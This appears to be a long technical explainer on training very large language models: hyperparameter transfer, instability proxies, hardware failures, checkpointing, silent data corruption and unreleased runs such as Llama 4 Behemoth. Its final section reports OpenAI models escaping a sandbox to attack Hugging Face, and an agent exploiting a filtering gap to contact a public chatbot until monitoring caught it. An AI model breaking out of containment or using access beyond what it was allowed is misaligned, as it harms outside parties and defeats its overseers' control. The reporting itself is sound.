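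muP seems to work partly for a different reason than its theory gives. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured how well updates lined up with inputs during language-model training and found that muP's assumptions held only briefly at the start. After that, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, kept the updates in proportion across widths. In their account, muP's scaling acts mostly as a gentler start to training. This doesn't make the method less useful, but it weakens the theoretical case for trusting it far beyond the sizes people have tested.

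MoE models add another difficulty, because a layer's output is an average over experts. If the contributions of *K* active experts point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, but the average doesn't shrink if they point the same way. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Vankadara, Haas et al., 2026) shows that under muP an MoE layer contains both kinds of contribution, so their balance shifts as experts are added. In the paper's tests, larger models sometimes learned more slowly and ended up worse than smaller ones.

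Their extension, the maximally scale-stable parameterization, restores the balance in two different ways:

- If the experts stay the same size while their number grows, it increases the variance of the starting weights in each expert's output layer in proportion to the number of experts.
- If the experts get wider too, it gives all the experts in a layer the same starting weights and relies on the router to make them diverge.

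Neither fix works in the other case. The best learning rate then stayed the same across the sizes tested, but the largest language model among them had only 2.5 billion parameters. The theory also assumes that the number of active experts grows with the total number of experts.

Researchers disagree about whether settings tuned on a small model, such as the learning rate, still work on a larger model that is sparser, meaning that it activates a smaller fraction of its experts for each token. Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, expect them not to, because each expert in a sparser model processes a smaller share of the batch while the attention layers still process all of it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, increased the number of experts from 16 to 128 without activating more of them, and the best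 learning rate stayed the same. But the neighboring rates they tested differed by up to a factor of three, so the test could have missed a small shift. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that the best learning rate rose slightly as models got wider.

Kim and colleagues then used muP for a real model at the Korean company Kakao, with 155 billion total and 17 billion active parameters. They trained five smaller models with 10.8 billion parameters each, all at different learning rates, for about 500 billion tokens. At regular intervals, they fitted a parabola to the five losses and took its lowest point as the best rate so far. The best rate fell as training went on, and they extended the trend to 10 trillion tokens, which gave a rate of 0.000385. The large run used that rate and had no loss spikes.

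The result is encouraging, but the trend line covers only 255 to 502 billion tokens, a factor of two, and the paper extends it by a factor of twenty. The paper acknowledges that there weren't enough resources to try other rates at full size, so the run shows that the rate was good enough, not that it was the best. The paper also says the large run used 98 times as much compute as the five small ones combined. The usual formula gives about 20 times, and a ratio near 100 better fits a comparison with a single small run.

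### Making small models fail like large ones

Even with a good learning rate, a large model can still fail to train well if it has a weakness that never appeared in the small ones. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found that raising the learning rate can provoke such weaknesses in small models. Two failures known from large models, oversized attention logits and drifting output logits, appeared in models as small as a few million parameters. The remedies that worked in large models also worked in these small ones.

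They summarize a design's fragility as its learning-rate sensitivity:

sensitivity = average over η of [min(*L*(η), *L*₀) − *L*\*]

*L*(η) is the final loss at learning rate η, *L*\* is the best loss at any of the rates, and *L*₀ is the loss before training, which caps the penalty for a run that diverges. The experiments used seven rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. If six of the runs reach a loss of 3.0 and one diverges past a starting loss of 10.4, the sensitivity is (10.4 − 3.0)/7, or about 1.06. Sensitivity increased with model size, and it increased faster with more layers than with wider layers. muP kept the best learning rate steady but did not reduce the sensitivity.

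Wortsman and colleagues used small runs to predict correctly that a larger one would diverge. Every run whose largest attention logit exceeded about 10,000 had diverged, so they plotted the largest logit against model size and extended the curve. From this they predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

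Tracking trends also revealed an unexpected problem. Adam adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the denominator of each update to avoid dividing by zero. Gradients shrank as models grew, and in the largest model they approached that constant. A gradient equal to the constant produces an update half as large as intended. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss.

Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, not the sudden spikes that caused most of the rollbacks in the K2-Horizon runs. They also used dense models, so their tests could not reveal problems with routers or experts.

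### Qwen's test of a new design

In August 2026, the Qwen team applied stress tests to a modern MoE design. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion total and 6 billion active parameters, plus 51 billion in lookup tables stored outside the AI chips. The model uses Muon for most of its weights, whereas the older Qwen3.5 recipe used AdamW. Like V4, it carries four lists of numbers per token between layers instead of one, but its gated residual multiplies each number by a learned factor between 0 and 1 before a layer reads it.

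The team ran the tests on a 28-layer model with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They held the learning rate constant at two or four times the best value to imitate the long period at a high rate in a production run. A step counted as a spike if its loss was more than 0.1 above the median of the surrounding 201 steps.

| Design | Learning rate, relative to the best | Spikes per 10,000 steps |
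|---|---|---|
| Old structure, AdamW | 2× | 4.3 |
| Old structure, Muon | 2× | 0.2 |
| Gated residual, Muon | 2× | 0.2 |
| Old structure, AdamW | 4× | 183 |
| Gated residual, Muon | 4× | 0 |
| AdamW without the gate | 3× | 32.0 |
| AdamW with the gate | 3× | 3.2 |

Much of the improvement comes from Muon. At twice the best learning rate, Muon accounts for all of it. At four times the best rate, the old architecture with Muon never reached the gradient clipping threshold, while the AdamW run exceeded it on 213 of 19,932 steps.

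The runs in the last two rows differ only in the gate, which cut the number of spikes by a factor of ten. The team argues that a network trained at a high learning rate needs some way to rescale its values, and that without a gate it does this by growing extreme outliers, which make it fragile. This is good evidence for the gate, though the comparison used AdamW and left out the other parts of the gated residual.

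The full training run then had no loss spikes, and Qwen did not need QK-Clip or limits on the values inside the experts. Over the first 276 billion tokens of a comparison, the old structure with Muon had a typical gradient about twice as large as those of the gated versions, and it was the only one to reach the clipping limit. The difference found in the stress test was therefore real, although the old structure might also have finished training.

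Qwen chose its settings by fitting a formula for the best learning rate and batch size to small runs, rather than by using muP. It then checked the predicted learning rate on a model with 156 billion parameters. Raising or lowering the rate by a factor of 1.4 changed the final loss by less than 0.001, while the old recipe gave a loss 0.0078 higher. A learning rate extrapolated from small runs can therefore be moderately wrong with almost no effect on the final loss.

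None of this directly tested a model with trillions of parameters. Flash-Next has five times as many total parameters as the stress-test model but only twice as many active ones. A ten-trillion-parameter model would have 80 times as many total parameters as Flash-Next and, at K3's sparsity, about 60 times as many active ones.

### What small runs miss

Some problems appear only after post-training. The Qwen team removed the position information from its full-attention layers, and this made little difference in pretraining. But after post-training, the model was much more likely to keep generating text without stopping. The team also let each layer read only two of the four lists. Pretraining loss and benchmark scores hardly changed, but the model was clearly worse after post-training. A lab can catch such problems with a ladder only if it post-trains the small models too.

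A change in the loss can also be a poor guide to the change in benchmark scores. Widening the residual from one list to four, with fixed mixing weights, reduced the loss by 0.021 and raised the average benchmark score by 1.6 points. Letting the weights depend on the text reduced the loss by only another 0.002 but added 2.0 points. Quadrupling the size of the lookup tables lowered the loss from 1.541 to 1.526, but the score on a mathematics test fell from 37.3 to 35.3.

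Other problems depend on a model's size or on how long it has trained. Values in K3's compressed expert path reportedly began to grow out of control at 2.8 trillion parameters, and a time-bomb spike can appear late in a run. But problems do sometimes show up in small runs first, as one did in Moonshot's 53-billion-parameter test model before K2.

### Stepping up or jumping

A lab with a good series of increasingly large trial runs must still decide how much larger the final model should be than the last trial model. It can fully train a one-trillion-parameter model before attempting ten trillion, or go straight to the larger one.

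With the same number of tokens and the same sparsity, the intermediate one-trillion-parameter model takes a tenth of the large model's compute, which would cost about $29 million at the price given earlier. That may be too much to spend only to reduce the risk of failure. If a failure would waste half of the large run, the intermediate run has to lower the chance of failure by 20 percentage points to pay for itself. But the developer can also release the smaller model as a product. DeepSeek, for example, released V4-Flash alongside V4-Pro, though V4-Flash took only about a quarter as much compute.

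The better argument for going straight to the larger model is that it saves time. Pretraining the smaller model might take only a day on 100,000 GPUs, but post-training and evaluating it could take weeks, and Qwen's hidden problems appeared during those stages. A competitor that skips this work on a smaller model can release its larger one sooner if nothing goes wrong.

One compromise is to train several sizes in parallel, as Musk said in April that xAI was doing with models of up to ten trillion parameters. If the models are equally sparse and each gets the same number of GPUs and tokens, a one-trillion-parameter model finishes when the ten-trillion-parameter one is a tenth of the way through. At that point, engineers can still stop the large run or change its learning rate, but they can't change its basic design without starting again. A flaw that all the models share would also affect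 every run at once.

Jumping to a larger model is therefore most reasonable when it differs from a finished one only in size. It is riskier when the lab also changes the optimizer, the attention and the experts, because any of them could then cause a failure, and the lab would have to go back to smaller models to find out which one did.

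## Hardware and software failures in long runs

Small trial runs rarely show how often a large run will break down, because breakdowns become frequent only when thousands of chips run together for weeks. Most large runs are synchronous, so every GPU has to finish its part of a step before any can start the next. If one GPU stops responding, the rest wait for weights or gradients that never arrive. An engineer, or more often an automatic system, must then find the faulty machine, replace it, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the steps completed after it was saved.

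### How often something breaks

If faults are independent and each GPU runs for *m* hours on average before a fault stops the job, a job on *G* GPUs runs for an average of *m*/*G* hours between failures, so using ten times as many GPUs makes failures ten times as frequent.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a detailed record. Meta pretrained a dense model with 405 billion parameters on 16,384 H100 GPUs and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Hence

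*m* = 16,384 × 54 × 24 / 419 ≈ 51,000 hours,

or nearly six years per GPU.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17% |
| Other GPU problems | 48 | 11% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

GPUs and their memory caused 64% of the interruptions by these counts, although the paper's text gives 58.7%. Meta also deliberately stopped the run 47 times, for example to update firmware. Even so, more than 90% of the time went to useful training, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

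At the same failure rate, 100,000 GPUs would run for about 30 minutes between failures, and a million GPUs for about three minutes. But the rate varies a lot between clusters. Meta trained OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, on 992 older A100 GPUs and published the logbook in 2022. Over about two months, Meta's engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 servers, according to *How Hard Is It to Train a Large Language Model*. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites over 40 interruptions in two weeks of the run. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a similar rate for another Meta job, with 7.9 hours between failures on 1,024 GPUs.

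Meta has since become better at removing bad GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs in which faulty GPU computation caused only 7.4% of interruptions. Memory was the leading cause, at 22.9%.

| Job | GPU-hours per failure | Implied time between failures on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 992 GPUs | about 8,000 | 5 minutes |
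| Meta job, 1,024 GPUs | 8,000 | 5 minutes |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 51,000 | 30 minutes |
| Meta's recurring job, 32,000 GPUs | 83,000 | 50 minutes |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | 18 minutes |

The last two rows come from the same paper, which doesn't explain why the larger cluster is so much worse. The network may be part of the reason, since a cluster that size spans several buildings. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, cites an estimate that even if each network link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail within half an hour.

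### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving a checkpoint takes time, but a run that saves rarely loses more work when it fails. Let *c* be the time one save takes, *t* the time between saves and *M* the time between failures. A failure strikes on average halfway between two saves, so the share of time lost is about

*L* = *c*/*t* + *t*/(2*M*)

The loss is smallest where the derivative, −*c*/*t*² + 1/(2*M*), is zero:

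*t* = √(2*cM*), which gives *L* = √(2*c*/*M*)

With 30 minutes between failures and a one-minute save, the best interval between saves is 7.7 minutes, and the run loses about a quarter of its time. A five-second save shortens the best interval to 2.2 minutes and cuts the loss to about 7%. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* applies the formula to Llama 3, with a 2.5-second save every four minutes, and gets a loss of 2.1%.

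The fastest way to save the training state is for each server to copy its part into another server's memory instead of ordinary storage. If a server fails, its replacement reads the copy from there. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report saving this way after every step with less than 0.9% overhead.

A run can lose data if a server and its backup fail together. Suppose that 100,000 GPUs sit in 12,500 servers, that two servers fail per hour, and that a replacement needs ten minutes to fetch its data. Over 90 days there are about 4,300 failures, and each time the backup has a 1 in 37,500 chance of failing during those ten minutes. The chance of losing data during the run is therefore roughly one in nine. A second backup cuts it to about 1 in 300,000 if failures are independent. But a power cut can take down a whole rack at once, so ByteDance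 places backups outside the group of machines likely to fail together, and labs still write occasional checkpoints to storage.

### The time it takes to restart

The formula leaves out the time spent restarting. If each restart takes *r* minutes, restarts take up a further *r*/*M* of the time, however often the run saves. With half an hour between failures, ten-minute restarts take up 33% of the time, far more than five-second saves do. The share of time lost to restarts also grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, while the share lost to checkpointing grows only with the square root of that number. At a million GPUs, with three minutes between failures, another failure would interrupt about 96% of ten-minute restarts.

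Salpekar and colleagues measured restarts of up to ten minutes on 98,000 GPUs, even after much work to shorten them. Requesting new machines from the scheduling system could take five minutes. Setting up connections between GPUs took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs, and the first step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. If a failure occurred every 18 minutes and each restart took ten, only 8 minutes in every 18, or 44%, would go to training.

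Keeping spare servers running removes most of the wait for replacements, and a lab needs few spares. If two servers fail per hour and a repair takes a day, 48 spares are enough for a cluster of 12,500 servers. In ByteDance's tests on 16,384 GPUs, such spares made recovery up to 10.87 times as fast.

Finding the fault can take longer than replacing the machine. Some failures produce no error message, and the job hangs until a timeout, which is 30 or 60 minutes in the usual communication software. On 100,000 GPUs, a 30-minute hang wastes 50,000 GPU-hours. ByteDance therefore removes a whole group of suspect machines instead of searching for the faulty one. Meta built a tool that traces which GPUs the others are waiting for, and it found the faulty server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately injected failures.

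A slow component can be harder to find than a failed one, because the job keeps running, but only as fast as its slowest component. *MCCL* cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average.

### Training with a part missing

The whole cluster does not need to restart after a failure if it holds several complete copies of the model. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs, each holding one copy. When a GPU fails, only its replica shuts down, and the other 11 keep training. Once repaired, the replica copies the current weights from a healthy one, contributes a gradient of zero for that step and then applies the same combined update as the rest, so all 12 are identical again.

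The team tested this on a dense model with several trillion parameters by shutting down a replica. Out of every 18 minutes, they calculate, the cluster would train at full strength for 8, stall for 3 and run with 11 replicas for 7:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

The three-minute stall assumes two fixes that the team made after the test and had not yet tried at full scale. In the test, the failure stalled training for about three minutes and the replica's return stalled it for another 100 seconds, which works out to about 72%. Either figure is much better than 44%.

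Losing a replica also shrinks the batch, which could in principle harm the model. Meta tested this on 256 GPUs using models with 3 billion active parameters, and found brief fluctuations but no clear difference by the end of training. Repeating the comparison at full size would have taken too much compute.

Each replica must hold the whole training state, so larger models need larger replicas. This is not yet a serious constraint, because a ten-trillion-parameter model's training state can fit in eight GB300 racks. Those racks contain 576 GPUs, compared with 8,192 in one of Meta's replicas.

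Google used a similar method for a production model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous training on several 8,960-TPU pods in different data centers, with hardware failures several times an hour. The system dropped the affected group of chips and continued training at about 97% of normal speed. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more.

Google's hardware makes replacement easier too. A full pod of Ironwood TPUs has 2,304 host computers, and if each were available 99.9% of the time, all of them would be available at once only about 10% of the time. In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) explain that optical switches can connect any of the pod's 64-chip blocks to one another, so a pod can run four jobs of 2,048 chips and keep 16 blocks as spares.

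Looser coupling could help at larger scales. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides a run among learners that don't have to wait for one another at every step. It simulates 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. Goodput, the share of time spent on training progress that isn't later lost, was 70% with two learners and 93% with 16. The average test score with 16 learners was 53.9, compared with 54.5 without failures, but the model had only 2 billion parameters.

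Another option is to do some of the work twice, so that a failure loses nothing. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a version of this with up to 600,000 GPUs that took 40 to 50% less time than ordinary replication. This method still needs two to three times as much computation, so it makes sense only where restarts would otherwise take up most of the run.

### Wrong numbers without an error

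A chip can also return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. It usually comes from a hidden defect that appears only under certain conditions or after long use, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). In a synchronous run, the error spreads immediately because one wrong gradient becomes part of the update that every copy of the model applies.

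The harm done by a bit error depends on which bit is wrong. If the number 0.01 is stored in BF16, an error in its last bit changes it by less than 1%, while an error in the first bit of its exponent turns it into about 3 × 10³⁶. Salpekar and colleagues found a case in which 32 neighboring parameters, out of two trillion, jumped by more than 10 million. Numerical errors and silent corruption interrupted their 32,000-GPU job 37 times, and the engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to identify faulty GPUs.

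The most direct check is to repeat a calculation and compare the results. This works only if a healthy machine gives exactly the same answer every time, and it may not, because rounding depends on the order of addition. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Engineers therefore have to fix the order of every sum across thousands of chips.

During the Gemini 2.5 training run, Google's system checked for data corruption by repeating any step with suspicious measurements and comparing the results chip by chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps and found corruption in 6% of those, or about one in 6,700 of all steps. Finding the faulty chip took minutes, compared with many hours on earlier runs.

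A check triggered by suspicious measurements can miss errors that leave those measurements looking normal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* found that the loss can stay similar while the parameters drift away from their correct values. Meituan instead ran its checks during idle moments in the computation, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). Google built self-tests into Ironwood's circuits.

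Researchers are also looking for ways to protect against corruption with less computation. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that errors in the attention queries and keys did lasting damage, so their system repeats that part of the calculation and adds other safeguards. The system slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76%. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for harmful updates and redo the latest step when they find one. The largest model in either study had 1.3 billion parameters. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much corruption goes unnoticed in large runs.

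### The summation bug in GPT-4.5

Software faults can look like faulty hardware. In a video discussion in April 2025, members of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team described a bug that had puzzled them during the model's training run. Deciphr AI's notes, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, record that the team voted on the likely cause and that the right answer "got the least votes". The bug was in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a programming library that much AI software depends on.

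Timewell identifies the function as torch.sum and reports that the team had first suspected more complicated code it had written itself. Certain patterns of data triggered a rarely used path in the function, which then read or wrote the wrong part of memory. An engineer eventually found the faulty line by reading through the code, and fixing it resolved several problems that had seemed unrelated.

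A small trial run would probably miss a bug that is rare on any one GPU. Suppose a bug occurs once every 1,000 steps on 100,000 GPUs and is equally likely on each. In a test on 100 GPUs, it would occur about once every million steps, and most full runs are shorter than that.

The symptom of a failure often doesn't reveal its cause. In one month, 62 of ByteDance's large jobs stopped because a program accessed memory it should not have. The engineers attributed 41 of these failures to their colleagues' code and 21 to the hardware or system software.

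### Measured goodput

Reported goodput is mostly around 90% or higher, but companies measure different things.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) covers a model with a trillion parameters and counts slow running as lost goodput. The run reached 90.0% goodput on about 8,000 GB200 GPUs, with 51 hours of overhead. Slower computation accounted for 18 of those hours, stopped training for 14, and repeated steps for 6.5. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much a new system can improve during a run. Goodput was 77.0% over 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, but after fixes it reached 92.3% in the last fifth of the steps.

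| Run | Chips | Reported share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 | over 90% | Useful training time |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | several pods of 8,960 | 93.4% | Time spent computing |
| ByteDance job (2025) | 9,600 | up to 97% | Productive time |
| LongCat-Flash (2025) | tens of thousands | 98.48% | Availability |
| Meta's recurring job (2026) | about 32,000 | 95–97% | Effective training time |
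| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | about 8,000 | 90.0% | Ideal time divided by actual time |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 | 77.0% | Time on steps that were kept |
| Meta's replica test (2026) | 98,000 | 80% | Projection from a short test |

Google's 93.4%, for example, includes steps that the system later repeated or discarded. These were about 4.5% of all steps, so the share of time that produced lasting progress was closer to 89%.

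### What failures add to the cost

The number of failures in a run depends on its total GPU-hours. The ten-trillion-parameter run priced earlier at $290 million takes 25 million GPU-hours, so at Llama 3's failure rate it would fail about 490 times, whether it used 100,000 GPUs for ten days or 12,000 for three months. Each failure stops the whole cluster, so restarts cost more on a larger one. At $11.50 per GPU-hour, ten-minute restarts would add about $94 million on 100,000 GPUs and $11 million on 12,000.

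Failures therefore raise the cost of runs this size but don't prevent them. A lab can limit that cost by using fewer chips for longer, or it can spend more to finish sooner and use replicas to reduce the waste. Immature hardware is an exception. DeepSeek's reported failure to train a model on Huawei chips involved unstable hardware, and the GPT-4.5 team said failure rates were high early in each new chip generation.

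The 100-trillion-parameter model considered earlier would keep a million GPUs busy for more than three months, with a failure about every three minutes. If every failure required a ten-minute full restart, the run could never finish. The methods that might make such a run possible have so far run at that scale only in simulation.

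## Runs that are stopped, paused or never released

After most failures, the lab reloads a checkpoint and carries on. Sometimes it stops the run instead, perhaps because the model is turning out badly or the lab thinks it unsafe to continue. Labs also stop mentioning some planned models in their announcements. Many of these runs did not end early, and only some of those that did ended because of a technical obstacle, but outsiders tend to call them all failed runs.

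### What counts as partial completion

A run is partially complete if it ends permanently before reaching its planned number of tokens or finishing its planned training stages. A run that stops after 15 trillion of 30 trillion planned tokens is half complete. A model that finishes pretraining but never gets its planned post-training is also partially complete.

A run is complete if it carried out its own plan, even if a good model would need more training. The ten-step test on Frontier produced a useless model, but it was complete because it did everything Dash and colleagues had planned. The Megatron-Turing NLG run was also complete because it reached its target number of tokens, even though its learning-rate schedule extended beyond that point.

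Four other situations can look the same from outside:

- A finished model kept private. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the release of its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety.
- A delayed start. The lab has not yet run a single step, so there is no unfinished model.
- A deliberate pause. The lab saves a checkpoint, stops, and later continues from the same step.
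- Silence about a run's state. The Decoder notes that Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, the larger model in that series. This doesn't reveal whether the training run finished, ended early or never began.

A paused run becomes a partially completed one if the lab never resumes it, so its classification can depend on when it is assessed. SpaceX was training Grok 5 in May 2026 but had not released it by early December, which could mean slow post-training, a restart or an unannounced cancellation.

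### What a stopped run leaves behind

A checkpoint from the middle of a run usually performs worse than it could because the learning rate is still high. Each update is partly noise because it is based on one batch of text, and large updates keep moving the parameters away from their best values.

A model with one parameter shows the size of the effect. Let *x* be the parameter's distance from its best value, λ*x*²/2 the extra loss this causes, η the learning rate and σ² the variance of the noise in the gradient. Once the parameter has stopped making progress, the variance *V* of *x* stays the same from step to step:

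*V* = (1 − ηλ)²*V* + η²σ²

For a small learning rate, this gives *V* ≈ ησ²/(2λ), so the average extra loss is λ*V*/2 ≈ ησ²/4. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore removes about nine tenths of the extra loss. But the parameter settles more slowly at a lower rate, so labs reduce the rate gradually over the end of the run, often the last 10 to 20%.

The older cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve from near the start of the run to its planned end. Halfway through, the rate is still about half its maximum. Hoffmann and colleagues found that models were clearly worse when the schedule was more than about 25% longer than the run, so a lab using this schedule needs to know in advance how long the run will be.

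With a constant learning rate, the lab can decide later when to end the run. If it decides to stop at 15 trillion tokens, it can go back to its checkpoint from 13.5 trillion and repeat the last 1.5 trillion while lowering the rate. For a run planned at 30 trillion tokens, this repeat uses 5% of the original budget. The lab can also keep the high-rate checkpoint in case it later decides to resume the longer run. However, a constant rate may cause loss spikes late in training, as the K2-Horizon team suspected.

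The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 gives a rough idea of what the missing data would be worth. In their fit, the penalty for limited data is 410.7/*D*^0.28, where *D* is the number of tokens. Halting a 30-trillion-token run halfway raises the loss by

410.7/(15 × 10¹²)^0.28 − 410.7/(30 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.084 − 0.069 = 0.015.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the same data from a figure in the original paper and got an exponent of about 0.37 instead of 0.28. The table shows both fits.

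| Share of the 30 trillion tokens completed | Rise in loss, 2022 fit | Rise in loss, 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| 50% | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| 75% | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 90% | 0.002 | 0.001 |

In both fits most of the benefit comes early, but their estimates of the second half's benefit differ by a factor of two. That isn't surprising, because the original experiments used at most about 500 billion tokens, a sixtieth of 30 trillion. The experiments also used dense models, and the formula assumes that the shorter run gets its own full reduction in learning rate.

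The formula also treats all tokens as equally useful, which they often aren't. Labs tend to save some of their best data for the end of training and use longer texts late in the run, as DeepSeek did with V4. A model stopped halfway would miss both unless the lab added shortened versions of those stages. A small rise in loss also doesn't affect test scores predictably, as the Qwen team's experiments showed.

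A checkpoint's value depends on why the lab stopped the run. If the lab needed the chips for something else, the checkpoint is undamaged and the lab can finish the run cheaply. If the run diverged slowly, all the checkpoints from the last few weeks may be damaged. If the design has become outdated, the checkpoint works, but the lab may have no reason to spend more on it. It can still be useful for training a smaller model.

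### Llama 4 Behemoth

The best-known large model that was never released is Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, an MoE model with nearly two trillion total parameters and 288 billion active parameters. Meta announced it in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) on April 5, describing it as "still training", and released two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, the same day.

The announcement includes enough detail to estimate the compute. Meta used 32,000 GPUs at 390 trillion operations per second each, and its data mixture had more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth was to see 30 trillion of them,

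*C* ≈ 6 × (288 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which would take about 48 days at that speed. A forum discussion, *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, arrives at much the same total and puts utilization at only 20% of the chips' 8-bit peak.

This is more than five times the compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and not far below the 6 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP estimated earlier for a sparse ten-trillion-parameter model. Behemoth needed so much compute because it used about 14% of its parameters for each token. At Kimi K3's ratio, a two-trillion-parameter model would use about 75 billion parameters per token, roughly a quarter as many as Behemoth.

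Pretraining may already have been finished when Meta described Behemoth as "still training". The same announcement describes the model's post-training, for which Meta discarded 95% of its worked examples and rebuilt its reinforcement learning system. Meta also claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, and it had already trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's outputs.

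Almost everything known about what happened next comes from anonymous accounts. The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-May that Meta had delayed the model. According to Nusca's (2025) summary for Fortune, the release had slipped first to June and then to "fall or later", though Meta had never publicly committed to a date. investingLive's *Meta delays rollout of flagship AI model amid internal performance concerns* (2025) lists the reasons given in the Journal's report: engineers saw only small improvements over earlier models, training problems were limiting real-world performance, and executives were frustrated with the team. The Decoder notes that a Meta spokesperson declined to comment to the Journal.

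In July the New York Times, also citing unnamed people, reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal results. By then Meta had set up a superintelligence lab, and teams working on Behemoth had stopped testing it, according to Analytics India Magazine.

Meta's benchmark claims are not enough to show whether the model was good, because outsiders never got to test it. The claims also warrant caution because Meta had submitted a specially tuned version of Maverick to a popular leaderboard, where it ranked second. The version Meta released ranked about 32nd, according to Codersera, a technology site. The site quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit".

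Codersera adds that Meta had still not released Behemoth by April 2026 and had given no public timeline. *Llama 4*, a page of technical notes, states as fact that Meta "aborted" the model because of poor performance. That is a reasonable reading of the anonymous accounts, but the reorganization is another possible reason, since a new lab with new leaders might have dropped even a fairly good model that it hadn't designed.

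In April 2026, Meta's new lab released the company's next flagship, Muse Spark, a closed model outside the Llama family. Meta did not publish the model's parameter count, so the release doesn't show whether the company had given up on models of Behemoth's size.

If the Times account is right, Behemoth is a finished model kept private, or at most one that missed part of its post-training. It therefore suggests that a completed model with two trillion parameters can fail to justify its cost, but it is poor evidence that a model of that size was too large to train in 2025. Moonshot's release of the larger Kimi K3 the following year also suggests that the size itself was not the problem.

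### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and fall of 2026, both times because of what its models had done rather than because training wasn't working.

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a test environment that is supposed to have no internet access, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gives two reasons for slowing down: this incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while smaller runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. The headline calls this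 a pause, though it was a delayed start if the run had not yet begun.

The second incident was smaller but led to a broader pause. On September 20, an agent in training on a search task found a gap in the filtering of the system that translates web addresses, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then testing the system further. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) concludes that the security improvements made after the Hugging Face attack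 were insufficient.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. Eleven days on 100,000 GPUs is about 26 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the ten-trillion-parameter run would need. OpenAI has not disclosed how many GPUs the pause affected, and it could use them for other work in the meantime. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services kept running, and the paused runs could resume from their checkpoints without losing progress.

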